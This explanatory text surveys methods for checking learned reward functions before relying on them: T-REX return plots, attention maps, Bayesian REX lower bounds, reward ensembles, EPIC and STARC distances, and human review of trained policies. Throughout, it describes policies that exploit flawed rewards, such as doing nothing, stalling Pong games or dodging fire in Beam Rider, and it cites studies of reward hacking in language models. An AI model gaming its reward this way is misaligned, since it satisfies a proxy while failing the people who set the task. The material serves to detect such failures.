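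People would not have to explain every choice, since accuracy on the swapped colours was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. But a program generated all the reasons in these experiments, and people's reasons may be vague or mistaken. Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested the method outside simulation. People also give only the reasons they think to mention, and someone ranking games of Breakout is unlikely to add that the player should leave the start screen.

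## Checking a learned reward before relying on it

Nobody can list in advance every way a learned reward might fail, so it needs tests that could reveal unexpected failures. The extrapolation theorem cannot serve as such a test, because checking its condition requires knowing the true reward in every state. The first practical checks need only recordings and the reward network, and later ones need a trained policy and people to watch it.

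### Plotting predicted against true return

To test T-REX's rewards beyond the demonstrations, Brown and colleagues collected runs of widely varying quality, some much better than the best demonstration. They plotted each run's learned return against its true return. If the reward extrapolates well, the points keep rising past the best demonstration. They rescaled the learned returns to the range of the true ones, so the plots show whether the two rise together but not whether they agree in size.

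The plots mostly agreed with the results of policy training. T-REX beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games whose plots were accurate: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Q*bert had a poor plot, yet its policy far outscored the best demonstration. A plot covers many kinds of run, while the score depends only on the behaviour PPO learns. In Q*bert, PPO learned the trick with Coily, which happened to earn points. A policy can therefore score well despite a poor plot, but a poor plot is still a good reason to look closely at what the policy does.

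These plots are easy to make in a simulator, which provides the true reward, so a policy can be trained on it with PPO to produce excellent runs. A task like tidying a kitchen has no formula for the true reward, and anyone who could record much better runs would use them as demonstrations. Holding back the best demonstrations is a partial substitute, since it tests extrapolation only a little beyond the training runs. With 12 ranked runs, for example, one can train on the worst eight and check whether the learned reward ranks the other four above them and in the right order.

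People's preferences can also replace the true returns. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a version of Kendall's coefficient that compares a reward's ordering of runs with a person's and allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the two orderings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ordering.

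In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six saw the trajectory alignment coefficient after every change, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The other five saw only the returns of each pair of runs, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. Both averages have standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

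*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) relies on the coefficient instead of training policies, partly because the coefficient reflects all the trajectories and not just the top-ranked ones. If PPO will maximise the reward, however, mistakes among the top-ranked trajectories matter most. Tien and colleagues found that rewards with over 99% accuracy on new comparisons, equivalent to a coefficient above 0.98 if there are no ties, sometimes still produced bad policies.

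*RoboReward* (2026) compares 22 reward models on recordings of real robots with human-verified labels, and finds that improvements in accuracy led to better policies. Accuracy can therefore help someone choose between reward models, though high accuracy does not make a particular reward safe to maximise.

The result of this check also depends on which runs are used. The walking robot's length reward would pass on ordinary walks, because longer walks also cover more distance. Adding a long run in which the robot stands still would show that the reward tracks length rather than distance.

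### Finding what the reward depends on

An attention map shows which parts of an image affect the predicted reward. For T-REX, Brown and colleagues covered a 3-by-3-pixel square with the game's background colour, measured how much the prediction changed, and repeated this at every position in each of the four input images. On 84-by-84-pixel images, that takes about 27,000 predictions. They made maps for the observations with the highest and lowest predicted rewards in each game.

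This check doesn't require the true reward, and the observations with the highest and lowest learned rewards are informative even without the maps. In Beam Rider, the learned reward was highest when the player destroyed an enemy ship and lowest when the player lost their own. In Space Invaders, it was highest for a screen with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had reached.

The Enduro map shows that the prediction depended partly on the odometer, which the researchers had left visible when they covered the car's race position. A reward based on the odometer might still teach driving, but it would rely on a display of progress that a real task may lack.

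In Pong, the map highlighted the right objects, the ball and, to a lesser extent, the paddles, yet the reward favoured long, undecided games. The maps record the size of each change in the reward but not its direction, so they cannot show whether a ball near the opponent's edge raises or lowers the reward. Keeping the sign would help, but even a signed map can miss a wrong relationship between relevant inputs, such as the one between the spoon and the mouth in the feeding task. Brown and colleagues took the maps as a sign that their networks had learned relevant features, but a network can do that and still learn the wrong reward, as happened in Pong.

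One can also test a reward that takes a written instruction by changing the instruction while keeping the video the same. *Robometer* includes a test that scores every combination of videos and instructions from a set of unfamiliar tasks. If a video of closing a drawer scores as well for "pick up the cup" as for "close the drawer", the reward is not using the instruction.

### Measuring uncertainty with Bayesian REX

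T-REX produces one reward, although many others may fit the ranking equally well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which samples many plausible rewards and evaluates a policy under all of them.

The walking robot example shows why this helps. Suppose half the sampled rewards count distance and half count time steps, with the same penalty for falls. Run C earns 2 points under both. Standing still for ten time steps earns 0 under the first and 10 under the second, an average of 5. The average return therefore favours standing still, while a cautious estimate based on the lowest returns favours C.

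#### How it works

1. Train a network to turn each observation s into 64 features, φ(s). The training combines T-REX's ranking loss with four other tasks: predicting the action between two states, predicting the next state's features, estimating the time between two states, and reconstructing the image.
2. Freeze the network except for its last layer, so that the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s). Add up the features over each demonstration to get its total, Φ(τ).
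3. Start with random weights w of length 1. Change them slightly, rescale them to length 1, and calculate how probable the ranking is under the new weights, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as T-REX.
4. Accept the new weights if they make the ranking more probable. If they make it less probable, accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old one. Otherwise keep the old weights. Repeat this many times and record the weights after each step.

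This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. After enough steps, it samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability, or how plausible they are given the ranking and any prior assumptions. One such assumption in Bayesian REX is that the worst demonstration has a non-negative return.

To evaluate a policy, the researchers ran it 100 times and averaged its feature totals to get Φ_π. The policy's return under a sampled reward with weights w is w·Φ_π. The 5th percentile of these returns is the cautious lower bound. If the method's assumptions hold, the policy's return under the true reward exceeds this bound with 95% probability.

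Freezing the features makes sampling fast. With 12 demonstrations, testing new weights takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, plus a few calculations for the 66 comparisons. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to train a policy for every sample. Training one policy took more than ten hours on a graphics processor, so 100,000 samples would take over a century at that rate.

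Two of the feature-training tasks use the demonstrator's actions, so the full method does not learn from observations alone. A version with only the ranking loss still beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. The researchers do not report how well this version's lower bounds worked.

#### Scores in Atari games

They trained PPO on the average of the sampled rewards and, separately, on the most probable one. The demonstrations were the 12 used for T-REX, ranked by true score.

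| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Average reward | Most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the last two columns, but its separate evaluations support this order in four of the five games.)

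Both versions of Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game, although the most probable reward did so by only six points in Seaquest. Sampling may not explain the gains over T-REX, because Bayesian REX also trained its features differently and gave PPO the reward without a sigmoid.

#### Policies that exploit the reward

The more important test was whether the lower bound would expose a bad policy. The researchers compared four partly trained PPO policies with a policy that did nothing. The table gives results for the do-nothing policy and the PPO policy with the highest true score. Each cell shows the average learned return, followed by the lower bound.

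| Game | Best of the four PPO policies | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6; 31.5 | 102.5; −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9; 6.2 | 41.2; 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2; 192.9 | 245.9; −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8; 25.3 | 2,471.6; 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5; 63.8 | 18.8; 3.8 |

The average favoured doing nothing in three of the five games, while the lower bound did so in only one. In Beam Rider, a player that did nothing survived until the emulator stopped the game after 99,994 steps. The sampled rewards disagreed strongly about such a long run, so the bound was very low.

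In Seaquest, the bound failed because nearly all the sampled rewards assigned a high return to doing nothing. Adding one do-nothing run at the bottom of the ranking and resampling lowered the bound from 842.5 to −578.2.

The bound can also be low for a good policy. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, but its bound was −370.2, far below the bound for doing nothing. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the ranking contained little evidence about play at that level. After the researchers added one run of this policy to the top of the ranking and one run of doing nothing to the bottom, the policy's bound rose to 289.1. When a bound is low, it is therefore best to have a person judge the policy.

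In another Beam Rider test, the bound correctly gave a low rank to a policy that survived by moving back and forth between the enemies' lines of fire. But it ranked a policy trained with Bayesian REX, which scored 649 over 2,000 steps, above one trained on the true reward, which scored 2,135. PPO had trained the Bayesian REX policy to do well under the sampled rewards, so those rewards were not an independent test of it.

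Run length can also distort these comparisons. In one game of Space Invaders, one of the researchers hid behind a barrier and scored nothing. In another, they shot two columns of aliens and scored 315. The hiding game was longer and got a higher bound. When only the first 600 steps of each game were counted, the game that scored 315 had the higher bound.

### Ensembles and errors they share

A simpler way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward networks, as T-REX did for the robots, and treat their disagreement as a warning. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five T-REX networks.

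Unlike Bayesian REX, the ensemble ranked doing nothing below all four PPO policies in every game. But in Breakout and Seaquest, its average ranked the worst of the four PPO policies first. In Breakout, a policy that scored 389 got a much lower learned return than one that scored 2. The ensemble probably gave negative rewards at most steps in these games and therefore penalised long runs, whether good or bad. PPO trained on its Seaquest reward scored zero.

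Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. If five networks overrate a cheetah on its back by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points, they nearly agree, but all of them are wrong by about a point. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) mathematically separates the shared error, which changes the average, from the individual errors, which cause disagreement.

In experiments with language models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in the final stage, but some exploits remained because all the members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n unbiased reward models, the gap between the policy's expected true reward and the best achievable shrinks in proportion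 to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the optimal policy for the biased reward.

Bayesian REX has a similar weakness, because every sampled reward uses the same 64 features. If none of them records whether the cheetah is on its back, no choice of weights can penalise that position. Its developers state that the bounds depend on good features, enough sampling and accurate preferences.

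Newer work makes uncertainty estimates easier to add and test. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) fits a bell-shaped distribution around the last layer's weights after ordinary training, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people for. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates uncertainty estimates for both accuracy and calibration. When a calibrated model assigns 80% probability to each of its predictions on a set of comparisons, about 80% of those predictions are correct. A model that is well calibrated on recorded behaviour can still be poorly calibrated once a policy reaches new states.

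### Comparing reward functions directly

When the true reward is available, one can measure the learned reward's distance from it without training a policy. Subtracting one reward from the other does not work, because doubling every reward or adding potential shaping changes the reward values but not the best policy.

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes these harmless differences. It first converts each reward to

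C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average E is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. Potential shaping cancels out in this formula. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. If both rewards depend only on the state, as T-REX's does, EPIC's conversion reduces to γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. The distance then depends only on the correlation between the two rewards over the states reached.

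#### What the distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, the true return lost by optimising the learned reward is at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K measures coverage and must be large enough that, at every time step, neither reward's best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition appears in the chosen set.

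This guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, their typical size is 0.5, and γ = 0.99. Even with ideal coverage (K = 1), the theorem limits the loss only to 800D. The largest possible loss is 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless D is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.97. With K = 10, the correlation would have to exceed 0.9996.

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to produce a misleadingly small distance from the true reward. It matched the true reward in a maze except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the goal. On transitions from a random policy, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from comparisons. But the policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while the one trained on the learned reward scored −5.6, almost as good as training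 on the true reward (−5.2). Measuring the distance on a mix of random and expert transitions, which covered the spot, raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

#### Newer distances

EPIC's conversion pairs states at random, so it may evaluate a reward on impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are unreliable on such transitions and proposes DARD, a distance based on more realistic ones. Rewards that depend only on the state largely avoid this problem.

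Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, present a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. If a policy change raises the learned return, the resulting loss in true return is at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance,

where U is a constant that depends on the task and the version of the distance. There is also a lower limit on the worst possible loss, so a large distance means that some change that looks like an improvement would do real harm. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for one STARC version, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

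Estimates of the distance between rewards are less reliable in continuous tasks. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and an equivalent one, though the correct distance was 0. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, with the opposite of the true reward furthest away at 1.71. Such estimates can help choose between rewards but should not be used as a threshold for accepting one.

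*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduces a reward distance designed for sparse samples, because EPIC and DARD are sensitive to missing transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. According to the paper, STARC's better versions require estimating a policy's future returns, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy.

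All of these distances need another reward for comparison, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them mainly for data sets that include the true reward. When the true reward isn't available, Gleave and colleagues suggest training rewards by different methods and looking for a large group that agree. As with ensembles, these rewards may agree because they share a mistake.

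### Judging the trained policy

The final check is to train a policy on the learned reward and have people compare it with the best demonstration. They should see the runs in random order, without knowing which is which or what return the learned reward gives each one, and be free to report anything strange.

A bad policy can result from a bad reward or failed training, and comparing returns under the learned reward helps tell which. If the policy's return is lower than the demonstration's, PPO has not optimised the reward well. If it is higher but people prefer the demonstration, the learned reward is wrong. Comparing runs of equal length, or runs with fixed endings, avoids mistaking longer survival for better performance.

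The number of runs limits which failures people can find. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 runs.

A policy can also behave well in one environment even though its learned reward is wrong. As in the earlier three-action example, the best option may have the highest reward while the others have the wrong values, which matters only once the best option becomes unavailable. Blocking the usual route or goal, changing colours and camera angles, and extending the time limit can expose such errors.

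One should test the existing policy under the new conditions and also train a new policy there. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, moving the wall made the original policies run into it, which on its own would have suggested that their rewards were bad. But a new policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored −5.0, compared with −6.6 for one trained on the true reward.

### An acceptance procedure

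1. Hold back some of the best demonstrations and check that the reward ranks them above the rest. Include long, bad runs such as doing nothing.
2. Inspect the observations with the highest and lowest rewards, then cover or change parts of the input. Reject a reward that depends on a clock, a score display or the background.
3. Sample many rewards or train an ensemble. If doing nothing or repeating one action has a higher lower bound than the best demonstration, add that behaviour to the ranking and start again.
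4. If the true reward is available, calculate a distance using both ordinary and exploratory behaviour.
5. Retrain the reward and policy several times. Accept them only if people consistently prefer the policies to the best demonstration, including under changed conditions. Add any failures to the ranking and repeat the checks.

Approval should cover only the tested policy and conditions, because the policy may learn a new exploit with further training. For the same reason, the final round needs new test runs not already used to repair the reward.

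Some failures would still pass these checks. A robot that grips a jar too hard may look perfect on video, and the people judging the policy may share the mistaken preferences of those who ranked the demonstrations. A fault like Mirage's can also go unnoticed if neither the test runs nor the trained policies reach the state where the reward is wrong.
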